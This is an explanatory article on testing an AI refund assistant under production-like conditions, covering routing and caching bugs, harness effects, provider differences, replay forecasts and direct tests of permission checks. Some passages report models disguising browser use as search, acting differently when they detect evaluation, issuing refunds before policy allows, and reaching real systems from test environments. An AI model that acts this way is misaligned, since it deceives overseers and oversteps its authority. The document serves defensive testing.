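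Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases them first to small "canary" groups. Its evaluations didn't pick up the degradation users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Two other faults appeared in late August, one of them with a rewrite of the code that picks each word, and they caused different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a routine load-balancing change. It deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September and had it on all platforms by 18 September.

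The early stage was hard to catch. If a tester had sent 500 independent requests through the normal route while 0.8% were being misrouted, about four would have reached the wrong servers. Even if all four had failed, the pass rate would have dropped by less than one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for chance. Stickiness makes detection harder still. If the 500 requests had formed 50 conversations of ten messages each, and every conversation had stayed where it started, there would have been about a 67% chance (0.992⁵⁰) that none reached a wrong server.

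Running more tests helps only slowly. Logging which server answered each test request and comparing the results by server is more efficient, as is sending the same tests to each group of servers in turn. A tester who did either in early August would have compared good servers with bad ones directly, so the 0.8% would not have mattered.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously "on true production systems", giving the load-balancing error as an example of what these should catch. This is a sensible remedy because the change that made the error serious involved no new model or prompt, so it would not have triggered another round of release tests.

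### The March 2026 caching bug

A fault can also depend on what a user did an hour earlier. During a coding task, Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model can see why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic caches recent prompts, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, and drops them after a period of inactivity. When a user returns after a long break, the system has to process the whole history again.

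On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change meant to reduce that cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the older reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, it cleared the older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the bug also cleared the reasoning from the current turn. Claude kept working, with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Each request also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

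The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code separately), end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that opens a new session, checks something and closes it would never trigger it. A message-queue experiment running on the servers for staff only made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

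The tests before release included end-to-end ones, but every run starts a new conversation, so "tested end to end" can be true even though no test has resumed an idle conversation. The caching row of the shop's configuration table shows this difference. A customer who asks for a $140 refund may wait two hours for staff approval and then write again, and the testers have never seen what the assistant remembers at that point. They could add a few scenarios that actually wait, or shorten the idle limit to one minute in a test copy. The shorter limit also differs from the production path, but less than never resuming a conversation does.

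Anthropic has since undertaken to have more of its staff use the exact public build, and to introduce any change that could make the model less capable gradually. The first measure removes a difference in the client build and the second accepts that some differences will remain. (The same update covers a change to the system prompt in April that also got through testing.)

### How far the harness can move a score

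ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which gives an unusually clear measurement of the harness's effect. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses older material when a conversation gets long.

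| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run on the adapter also cost less than the best run on the standard harness, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW points out that Astra with no reasoning effort on the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort on the standard harness by 34 points.

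The two layers also interact. On the standard harness, changing the reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points, from 17.5% to 62.7%. On the adapter, it changes the score by about three points, though scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference. A tester who varied reasoning effort only on the adapter would conclude that it hardly matters, which is far from true on the standard harness. If the shop measures path differences one at a time, it may miss their combined effect.

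ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to answer different questions, so neither is correct in general. After its earlier experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI recommended retained reasoning and compaction because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex already use both. That is a good argument if the question is how those products behave, but it doesn't apply to a company whose own harness throws away old messages, because its customers would get something closer to the standard condition.

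Puzzle games that demand long memory may exaggerate the effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These differences are smaller than the gap on ARC-AGI-3 but would still reorder many rankings. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss and got averages between 74% and 80%. That range was within the variation it saw without changing anything. So the harness seems to matter most when a task takes many steps and uses tools, as handling a refund does.

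### The same model from different providers

If the shop used an open-weight model, it could rent the model from any of a dozen or more companies, but accuracy and speed would vary between them. Gao and colleagues compared 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B. Scores on HumanEval+, a programming test, ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%, and speed ranged from 248 to 2,988 tokens per second. Six of the services stored the model's parameters at 8-bit precision, which saves memory and computing time. On the maths test MATH-500, those six averaged 5.5 points below the 13 that used 16 bits. The exact sizes of the gaps may be unreliable, because the paper gives the largest gap on another maths test as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another.

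Services that host the same model can differ in more than precision. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classified 36 services for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Ten departed from what a customer might assume. Of these, eight used 4-bit parameters, six ignored the customer's temperature setting, and two documented that they insert their own system prompt (some did more than one of these). Setting the temperature to zero to make repeat runs more alike would have no effect on the six services that ignore it.

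The official service may also include software that isn't released with the parameters. When the developer of the vLLM fixes compared his results with Moonshot AI's, he learned that Moonshot's service renames all earlier tool calls into the format that Kimi K2 expects. It also prevents the model from calling a tool that the current request doesn't offer. vLLM did neither, and in the final test more than 300 of 1,325 tool calls failed validation. The programmer Simon Willison had remarked in August 2025 that knowing a host's numerical precision isn't necessarily enough to predict a model's performance, and that tool calling is particularly vulnerable.

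Companies that use closed models have a milder version of the same problem. At its worst, the August 2025 routing error sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On Amazon Bedrock the peak was 0.18%, and on Google Cloud's Vertex AI it was below 0.0004%. A developer who tested through Bedrock but whose product used Anthropic's own service would have had very little chance of seeing the error in testing.

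One check is to replay a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers with a reference. The evaluation tool EvalScope does this for Kimi K2. According to its documentation, EvalScope sends Moonshot's official prompts to the host and compares when the model calls a tool, and with what arguments, against recorded behaviour from the official service. This check suits the refund assistant, where a wrong argument means refunding the wrong amount.

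Mei and colleagues tried to detect a host that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. Their method scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for harmless differences such as temperature, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. In simulated audits where a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the method used 200 requests and flagged the host at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. False alarms stayed below 7% for every ordinary service. The researchers work for a company and evaluated their own method. They also built the mixtures themselves, so the results aren't evidence that any host cheats. The method needs a local copy of the model, and it doesn't detect every substitute reliably. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method flagged one company's version 69% of the time with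 long answers and 200 requests, but almost never flagged the version on the developer's own platform. Because the method looks for a different model, it can also miss a host that runs the right one at lower precision. With short answers, it rarely flagged the 4-bit services.

### When to leave the production path on purpose

Some differences between the test path and the production path are worth having. A test that issued real refunds would cost the shop money and add false entries to its accounts, so the dummy payment service is reasonable. The results can still show which refunds the assistant requested, for what amounts, and whether the permission check held them, but not what happens when the real payment service takes 40 seconds to answer and the harness tries again. A few real $1 refunds to a card the shop owns would test part of what the dummy service misses.

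Testing with invented customers protects privacy and can support claims about rules and tools, but it shows less about how the assistant copes with real people's spelling, half-finished sentences and order histories. Real conversations with the names removed are closer to real use, but choosing which ones to include changes what they represent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations for testing at OpenAI, but left out business customers, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed the use of their data. They note that their estimates best represent the traffic that remained.

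Long or expensive tests can also force a compromise. Moonshot AI's full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, but its check for reading text in images takes five minutes. The shop could similarly run a cheaper model in its harness every night and the production model once a week. The nightly runs would test whether the code still parses tool calls and enforces the two fixed rules, but they wouldn't show how the production model treats customers.

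Testers sometimes switch safeguards off to find out what a model would do without them, as the UK AI Security Institute did in 2026 when it measured a model's abilities. With its output filter off, the refund assistant might put a card number in 1% of its replies. The shop can use this figure to judge how much it depends on the filter and what an attacker could gain by getting round it. The testers have to switch the filter back on to measure how often customers see card numbers and how well the filter works.

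### Five ways to get closer to production

A staging copy is a second installation of the system that customers don't use. Testers replay traffic by feeding past conversations to a new version. In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of live requests while the old one continues to answer customers. A gradual rollout gives the new version to a small share of customers first. Continuous tests keep sending artificial requests through the live system.

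| Method | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging copy | The shop's code, prompts and settings | Live load, current data, the full set of servers | The copy slowly drifts away from production |
| Replayed traffic | The wording and mix of real requests | Customers' reactions to the new replies, the state of the tools at the time | Private conversations reach more people and systems |
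| Shadow run | Live requests, current data and real load | Customers' reactions, the effects of the new version's actions | A copied request issues a second refund |
| Gradual rollout | Everything, for the customers in the group | Rare situations that the group doesn't meet | Real customers suffer the failures |
| Continuous tests | The live path at every hour | The variety of real requests | Test orders get mixed up with real ones |

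A staging copy with only one group of servers can't send a request to the wrong group, so it would have missed Anthropic's routing error. Replaying single replies would probably have missed the caching bug, because the test software would have supplied the full history that Claude Code was failing to send. Continuous tests are well suited to catching faults like the routing error, which grew overnight, but they would have caught the caching bug only if some had left a session idle for an hour and then resumed it. A gradual rollout exposes real users to either fault, but this helps only if somebody compares those users' results with everyone else's, and Anthropic's canary groups were not enough in August 2025.

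Replayed traffic has more published evidence than the other methods. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply from each, have the new model write a replacement, and count how often it misbehaves. After release, they repeat the count on real traffic to check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way.

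The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or as about 7. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed substantially with GPT-5.4 or an earlier release, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change much better than OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts did. But for GPT-5.4 as a whole, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the forecasts beat the assumption that nothing would change. The largest error was for a behaviour they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

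To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in production, so any remaining gap had to come from the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its faults, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

The shop can use this check alongside the configuration table, which contains only the layers that somebody thought of. Replaying conversations with the current assistant can reveal that the test setup differs from production even if nobody knows how. Suppose the assistant wrongly requests a refund in four of every thousand real conversations. If the same version does so in only one per thousand when the testers replay those conversations, their setup misses most of these errors, and they should fix it before testing a new version.

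Tools are the hardest part to replay. The order that a customer asked about last month may have changed since, and the refund tool must not pay out again. When OpenAI replayed 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, it used a second language model to imitate the tools. At first, an automated judge could usually tell the imitation from the real session. After the researchers gave the imitating model a copy of the code as it was at the time and a database of past tool responses, the judge did about as well as chance. In OpenAI's experiments, replay still can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so rare and serious failures need tests that deliberately provoke them.

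### When the model can tell that it is being tested

A model can also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation, or consider what an evaluator would want to see. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, it may not behave as well with customers. OpenAI warns that such a model might misbehave in deployment if it wrongly believed that nobody was monitoring it.

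Building tests from production traffic removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluation, but almost 100% of traditional tests such as SWE-Bench. Two other measures, based on what the model wrote in its reasoning, gave similar results. This is good evidence that the replayed conversations look real to the model, but weaker evidence about its behaviour. A model that can label a test when asked may not behave differently in one, and a model that does behave differently may not mention the test in its reasoning.

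Outside testers rarely have production logs, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public conversations as a substitute. In OpenAI's comparison, forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. The public data is probably still useful to testers who would otherwise have to invent every prompt.

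Details in the refund assistant's tests could easily reveal that they are tests. The customer might be called Test User, her order number might be 12345, and the dummy payment service might return "TEST OK" for every request. The testers can copy the form of real names and order numbers, start from real customers' messages with the personal details changed, and make the dummy return exactly what the real payment service would. They should change the dummy first, because its reply goes directly to the model in the middle of the conversation.

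## Testing fixed controls directly

Even on the exact production path, a conversation tests a fixed control only when the model requests something that the control should stop. Suppose the refund assistant usually tells customers with large claims to wait for a colleague, and requests an over-limit refund in only 1% of conversations. The testers hold 200 conversations, and no unapproved refund over $100 goes out. On average, 200 conversations would include only two over-limit requests, and there is about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that they included none. The clean result may therefore reflect only the model's behavior and provide no evidence that the permission check works.

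A more careful model makes this kind of test weaker. If the next version requests an over-limit refund in one conversation per thousand, the chance that 200 conversations contain none rises to 82%. The testers could hold more conversations, but most of the over-limit requests would be for amounts like $140 or $250, and hardly any for $100.01.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a $500 refund limit. The researchers asked six models, ten times each, for an immediate $1,200 refund. They report that the limit held in 100% of the 60 trials, but only one over-limit request ever reached the check. They do separate the trials where the model never reached the check from those that tested it. In another setup, where the refund tool had no limit, refunds went out in 54 of 60 trials, so the same models'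 restraint could not be relied on. The researchers work for Skilder, a company whose software controls which tools an agent can use, and the control was a simulation of the company's own product.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes customer-service tests with 117 airline and 270 retail pairs in which the authorization checks ran but stopped no action. Results like these can show that a control doesn't interfere with ordinary work, but not that it stops forbidden actions.

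To test a control directly, testers find every place that enforces it, write the control's rule as a table, and send it tool calls they construct themselves, without using the model. They check both the control's decision and what happens afterwards. Then they run an end-to-end test to check that the control is connected.

### Finding every enforcement point

An enforcement point is the place in the code where a fixed control allows or refuses an action. One sentence of policy can need several enforcement points. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into checks on tool calls, includes an airline rule that the agent must get the customer's explicit "yes" before it changes the booking database. The check has to cover six tools, which book flights, cancel bookings, send certificates, change baggage, change flights and change passengers. Testing only the booking tool would not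 show whether the check is missing from the other five.

The shop's own-orders rule has to guard the refund tool, the look-up tool, and also the e-mail tool if its messages can include order details. The approval rule seems to need only one enforcement point, which the testers can check by listing every piece of code that can make the payment service pay out. They might find four: the refund tool, a job that pays held refunds once staff approve them, a job that tries again after a timeout, and a page where staff issue refunds by hand. Each should go through the permission check unless there is a good reason for it not to. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) calls this requirement non-bypassability, meaning that a tool call cannot execute unless the decision was to allow it.

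Checks on tool calls may miss some of what an agent does, according to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). ZTAC, one of the systems it covers, identifies the object a call would affect before deciding whether to allow the call, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object. The shop needs a similar check because a held refund may wait two hours for approval. The testers should try changing the amount from $140 to $190 after a staff member has approved it.

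### Writing the rule as a decision table

A decision table lists the conditions a rule depends on and gives the decision for every combination. Writing one usually brings up questions that the rule's wording left open. For example, "Refunds over $100 need human approval" doesn't specify whether two $60 refunds on one order count together, how to treat an amount in euros, or what happens when the software that collects approvals is down. The person responsible for refunds should answer these questions, not the testers. Suppose the shop charges only in dollars, adds up all refunds on the same order, and refuses over-limit refunds while the approval software is down.

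| Row | Customer's own order? | Positive amount in dollars? | No more than is left to refund? | Total refunds on the order over $100? | Staff approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | – | – | – | – | Refuse |
| 2 | Yes | No | – | – | – | Refuse |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | – | – | Refuse |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | Issue |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Given | Issue |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet given | Hold |
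| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Declined | Refuse |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Service unavailable | Refuse |

A dash means the condition makes no difference. Four yes-or-no conditions and four states of approval give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 64 combinations. Row 1 covers 32 of them, row 2 covers 16, row 3 covers 8, row 4 covers 4, and the last four rows cover one each. No two rows overlap and the total is 64, so the table covers every combination.

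### Sending constructed tool calls

A constructed tool call is a structured request that a tester writes in place of the one the model would have emitted. The testers pass it to the permission check in the same form the harness would. In the cases below, each test starts with a new $140 order, and the dummy payment service records what it receives.

| Case | Constructed call | Correct decision | Correct state afterwards |
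|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99.99 | Issue | One refund of $99.99 |
| 2 | $100.00 | Issue | One refund of $100.00 |
| 3 | $100.01 | Hold | No refund, one request waiting for approval |
| 4 | −$20.00 | Refuse | No refund and no charge |
| 5 | 90 euros | Refuse | No refund |
| 6 | $60.00, then a new request for $60.00 | Issue, then hold | One refund of $60.00, one request waiting |
| 7 | $60.00, then the same request again | Issue once | One refund of $60.00, nothing waiting |
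| 8 | $50.00 on another customer's order | Refuse | No refund, no order details in the response |
| 9 | $140.00 with the approval service switched off | Refuse | No refund, nothing waiting |

The first three cases are boundary values, meaning the threshold itself and the nearest amounts on either side. Programmers easily confuse "over" with "at least", and the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, contains a similar mistake. AWS sells a service that checks agents' tool calls against rules written in Cedar, its open-source policy language. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* limits refunds to "$500 or less", but its code allows only amounts `< 500`, so a refund of exactly $500 is refused. (Another AWS page words the rule as "less than $500", which matches the code.) One call for exactly $500 would have revealed this small error in a teaching example. Boundary cases are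 also a quick check on rules written by software. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) promotes a feature that automatically converts ordinary language into Cedar.

Case 4 matters because −20 is not greater than 100, so a check that makes only that comparison allows it. If the code adds −$50 to the order's refund total, a later refund of $150 brings the total to exactly $100 and goes out without approval. The same check allows NaN ("not a number"), a value software can produce for results such as zero divided by zero, because every greater-than comparison with NaN is false. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes a safer check, which allows a refund only if the amount is a finite real number within the permitted range. It rejects NaN, infinities and true/false values, which some programming languages treat as 1 and 0.

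Cases 6 and 7 contain the same amounts. A customer may be returning two $60 shirts, or a network fault may have sent one request twice, and the shop can distinguish the two only by an identifier attached to the request. The harness should create this identifier, because a model may write a new one when it retries. The check in *Capability Gates* refuses such actions if they arrive without a trusted identifier.

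The decision in case 6 also depends on the shop's records. Policies in AWS's service can read the inputs of the current call, but AWS says they can't use most other information about the context. A rule there could hold a single refund of $100.01 but couldn't add up earlier refunds, so the shop would have to put that part of the check inside the refund tool. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) includes another refund rule that needs stored data. Refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, and the history of tool calls may not contain the original method. The shop could add a tenth case in which the request names a different card.

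For case 9, *Before the Tool Call* requires a control to "fail closed", which means refusing when the policy is unavailable or the agent's credentials are invalid. The testers should also test the control with an approval service that takes a minute to answer and one that returns nonsense, because code that handles a missing service correctly may not handle a slow or faulty one.

Tests need to check the state as well as the decision because the two can conflict. If the refund tool pays first and runs the permission check afterwards, the check can correctly return "hold" after the money has gone. The dummy payment service's records would show the payment.

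The constructed calls also have to be possible. When Xiong and colleagues had software write tests for past bugs in agents' code, 7 of the software's 50 apparent detections were false alarms. One test left a required field out of a tool call and then expected the program to handle the omission in a way nobody had promised. Testers can reasonably send malformed calls on purpose if they know the correct response.

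### Proving that the control is connected

A permission check can pass all nine cases even if the production system never calls it. The testers therefore need an end-to-end test that reliably produces an over-limit request. They can replace the model with a short script that issues a $140 refund request whatever the customer writes, and leave the rest of the production path in place. They send one message each through web chat, e-mail and the partner API, then repeat all three with a script that requests another customer's order. These six tests cover two rules on three channels. If the testers mark each request, they can use the logs to confirm that it reached the check.

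Even a correct policy in AWS's service can fail to stop a refund. In LOG_ONLY mode, according to AWS, the service evaluates every request as though it were enforcing the policy but only logs the result. A tester who read the log would see the right refusals even though the refunds had gone out. The service also enforces its policies on tool traffic that passes through AWS's gateway, so if the shop's e-mail channel called the refund tool by another route, nothing would check those calls.

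The approval also needs a test. Under *Statement 27* of the Australian standard, agencies must test that human oversight and control work as required. For the shop, this means checking that a held refund appears in the staff's list with the right order and amount, that declining it stops the payment, and that approving it twice sends only one payment.

Finally, the testers can switch off the permission check in their test copy and run the six tests again. Any test that still passes was not testing the check.

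### Property-based testing

The nine cases cover only problems that somebody thought of. In property-based testing, the tester instead writes a statement that should be true for every input, and software generates random inputs to look for a counterexample. Two such statements for the refund rule are "the total paid out on an order without approval never exceeds $100" and "a refused request leaves the payment records unchanged".

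Suppose the check accepts negative amounts. After many random sequences, the software finds one with 14 requests that breaks the first statement. It then tries shorter and simpler versions until it can't simplify further, and reports a refund of −$0.01 followed by one of $100.01, a combination nobody had to think of. The running total is exactly $100.00, so the check issues both, and the shop pays out $100.01 without approval.

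These tests are fast because no model runs. The policy engine in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* made about 24,000 decisions per second on replayed recordings of requests. At that rate, a million decisions would take about 42 seconds. The shop's check may be slower, especially if it reads a database, but it will still be much faster than a conversation.

The difficult part is generating useful inputs. If the software picks order numbers at random, almost none of them will exist, so the shop will refuse nearly every request and rarely reach the comparison with $100. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with random access requests, which tended to refer to things that didn't exist. The Cedar team solved it by generating the data first and then requests that refer to it. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in their generated policies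 were just "true" or "false", which tests very little. With an additional generator, the comparable figure was 9.7%. The shop could do the same by creating a customer, then her orders, then refund requests for those orders and a few for other people's.

The testers need to choose the amounts with the same care. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) discusses a simple generator of whole numbers that stops at each step with probability ½, so it produces the number n with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Half of its output is zero, and a number above 30 appears about once in two billion attempts. If the shop used it for dollar amounts, a million tests would almost certainly include no request near the limit. Choosing evenly among all amounts from $0.01 to $10,000.00 isn't much better, because exactly $100.00 would come up about once in a million tests. The testers can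 instead draw, say, a third of the amounts from within five cents of the limit. They should also count how many generated requests fall under each row of the decision table, so that they notice if a row has none.

A good generator can take a lot of work to build and maintain. Cedar's took about six months to reach a working draft of 5,400 lines, and the team has had to change it in 39 of the 41 months since its release. Ng and colleagues have built software that derives such generators automatically and lets developers prove how often particular kinds of input appear. A refund request has only a few fields, so the shop can probably write its generator by hand.

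### Comparison with a reference implementation

Another way to find unexpected mistakes is to write the rule twice and compare the two versions on the same inputs. The second version, called a reference implementation, can be slow and lack most features, so it is easier to get right.

The shop's reference version might be twenty lines that follow the decision table row by row and keep past refunds in a simple list. The production version reads a database and handles timeouts. The testers feed both versions random sequences of requests. Suppose one sequence contains three refunds of $33.34 on the same order, totaling $100.02. The reference version holds the third refund, but the production version issues it. The testers then find that the production code rounds each refund to whole dollars before adding them, which gives $99.

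Amazon's tests of Cedar are a well-documented example of this method. Cedar decides whether a request to an application is allowed, so a mistake in it could affect every application that relies on it. The engineers wrote a 1,673-line reference model in Lean, a language that also supports computer-checked proofs. The production version, written in Rust, has 15,693 lines, partly because it includes optimizations, detailed error messages and some components that the model leaves out. The team runs each type of test for six hours every day, and most types try millions of random inputs in that time. For parts that have no reference model, such as the code that reads policies, the team uses property-based tests.

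These tests found 21 bugs, ten through comparisons and eleven through property-based tests. The engineers found another four while trying to prove statements about the model. When the two versions disagreed, the production code was not always at fault. In one case, the model wrongly rejected "::", which is a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a text differently, and neither was clearly wrong. The team dropped that feature because they decided it confused users more than it helped them.

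Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. For three of them, the tests never called the relevant functions. Three others required malformed input that the tests never produced. The remaining three required inputs that the generators produced too rarely or not at all. In one of those, the production code accepted an invalid decimal number, a kind of mistake that would matter in a refund amount. At least six of the nine bugs were therefore outside what the team had set out to test, and running the same tests for longer would not have found them.

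Comparison also helps when a company replaces an old control. In another Amazon project, described in *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, engineers wrote a new authorization engine and compared it against 10¹⁵ samples from production before deploying it. If the shop rewrites its permission check, it can run a year of past refund requests through both versions. If the results match, the new check behaves like the old one on those requests, including any mistakes the old one made.

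Different people should write the two versions. If one programmer writes both and misreads "over $100" as "$100 or more", both versions will give the same wrong result for exactly $100, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and runs the tests again. If a test that used to pass now fails, the suite has detected the fault, which counts towards its mutation score.

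For the refund rule, six inserted faults might be:

| Inserted fault | Case that detects it |
|---|---|
| "Over $100" becomes "$100 or more" | 2 ($100.00) |
| The limit becomes $101 | 3 ($100.01) |
| The check looks at this refund only, not the total | 6 (two requests for $60) |
| The check treats a repeated request as a new one | 7 (the same request twice) |
| The check no longer compares the owner with the customer | 8 (another customer's order) |
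| An unavailable approval service counts as approval | 9 (service switched off) |

The nine cases detect all six faults, so their score is 100%. A suite with one request for $50 and one for $140, both on the customer's own order, detects none of the faults. A coverage report would still show the comparison with $100 as fully tested, because one request is below $100 and the other is above it.

A score below 100% doesn't always mean that a test is missing, because some changes to the code don't change what it does. If the shop stores amounts as whole cents, "more than 10,000 cents" and "at least 10,001 cents" are the same rule. Somebody has to look at the undetected faults and decide which matter.

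### Ten open-source agents

The study by Xiong and colleagues provides the best available evidence on how well developers test this kind of code. To find model-dependent code, their analysis software marks every place where a program calls a language model. It then follows the output through assignments, function arguments and return values, adds any code whose execution depends on that output, and repeats the process until it finds nothing new. On average, this code makes up 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches, so it contains a disproportionate share of the agent's decisions. The shop's permission check would count as model-dependent code because it acts on a refund request from the model.

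The ten projects differ enormously in how well the developers' own tests cover this code:

| | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RD-Agent (lowest) | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average of ten agents | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| Kimi Code (highest) | 93% | 83% | 71% |

About 38% of the inserted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran, but no test detected them. More coverage alone would not catch the second group, because those tests need to check more of the results.

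Kimi Code's developers have written reusable tools that produce realistic model responses and imitate whole exchanges between the model and its tools, so a new test can get deep into the program with little work. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with a mutation score of 53%, also has many imitation components, but its developers built them case by case. The researchers looked closely at only these two projects, so this explanation of the difference is plausible but not established.

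In a random sample of 700 decisions in the model-dependent code, the tests exercised every outcome for 26% and did not reach another 50% at all. Explicit policy guards had the highest rate of full coverage, at 15 out of 30. Orchestration code, which coordinates agents and the order of their steps, had 14 out of 98 decisions fully covered. The gap is large, although 30 guards is a small sample.

The result for policy guards may be less reassuring than it looks. The researchers suggest that guards are easy to cover because a test can replace the policy with a fake that returns any chosen decision. Such a test checks the code that acts on the decision, but not the rule that makes it. If the shop's testers used a fake permission check that always returned "hold", they would confirm that the harness waits for approval, but the test would still pass if the real check had a limit of $1,000.

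The researchers' test generator found 122 bugs, of which 34 were already known and 88 were new. Eleven of the new bugs were in a project whose owners had archived its repository, so the researchers couldn't report them there. Developers have confirmed 69 of the other 77 new bugs, or 90%.

One of the confirmed bugs was in a fixed control. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets before it saves a history of its actions. The code removed them from text and simple lists, but not from lists inside other lists. The generated test put an invented secret in a nested list, saved the history and searched the file for it. A tester who only talked to the agent would have been very unlikely to trigger this bug. The shop's output filter could have a similar gap, such as finding a card number in a sentence but not in a table.

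### What direct tests leave open

A direct test shows whether the code follows the rule, but not whether the rule is right. In nine of Stettler and colleagues' 60 trials, a model wrongly issued a $500 refund that the customer had never agreed to accept in place of $1,200, even though the $500 limit worked exactly as written. A customer could also ask for $99 on each of five orders and receive $495 without human approval. The shop's managers would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

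A control can also work correctly on false information. If the harness attaches the wrong customer number to an e-mail, the own-orders rule will give the sender access to another customer's orders. The sign-in code therefore needs its own direct tests, particularly for e-mail, where no session identifies the sender.

A direct test also can't show what the assistant does after a control blocks an action. In another experiment by Stettler and colleagues, company policy allowed a refund only after the agent had offered two alternatives. Models issued the refund too early in 9 of 30 trials without a check on the order of steps, and in none of 30 with one. The check blocked a refund in eight trials. The model went on to complete a valid refund in six of these and didn't recover in the other two. Only conversations can show whether a blocked assistant explains the delay, gives up, or wrongly tells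 the customer that the refund is on its way.

Some controls look fixed but contain a model. Many companies use a second language model to read inputs or outputs and flag unwanted content. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* argues that this adds another layer of non-determinism, and that someone who can trick the first model may be able to trick the second. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), ordinary code blocks every action that would change data until a prompted model judges that the policy's conditions are met. Testers can use constructed calls to confirm that nothing gets through while the block is in place. The model's decision to lift the block can vary, so it needs repeated runs like any other model output. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends more focus on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards that constrain the actions of the system".

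### Checking the test environment's own isolation

The barriers around a test environment are fixed controls too. The shop's test copy must not reach the live payment service, the live order database or real customers' inboxes. In 2026, misconfigured test environments allowed AI models to reach real organizations' systems during evaluations. A test in which the model stayed inside is weak evidence that the barriers work, because the model may not have tried to get out. Two hundred polite conversations are weak evidence about the permission check for the same reason.

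The testers should therefore try to get out themselves, with a script that runs inside the environment under the same account and permissions as the assistant. First they list every route to the outside, including network connections, stored passwords, shared folders and the tools themselves. Then they write down what should happen on each route and make the attempt:

| Attempt from inside the test copy | Correct result | Where to confirm it |
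|---|---|---|
| Connect to the live payment service | No connection | The payment service's own access log |
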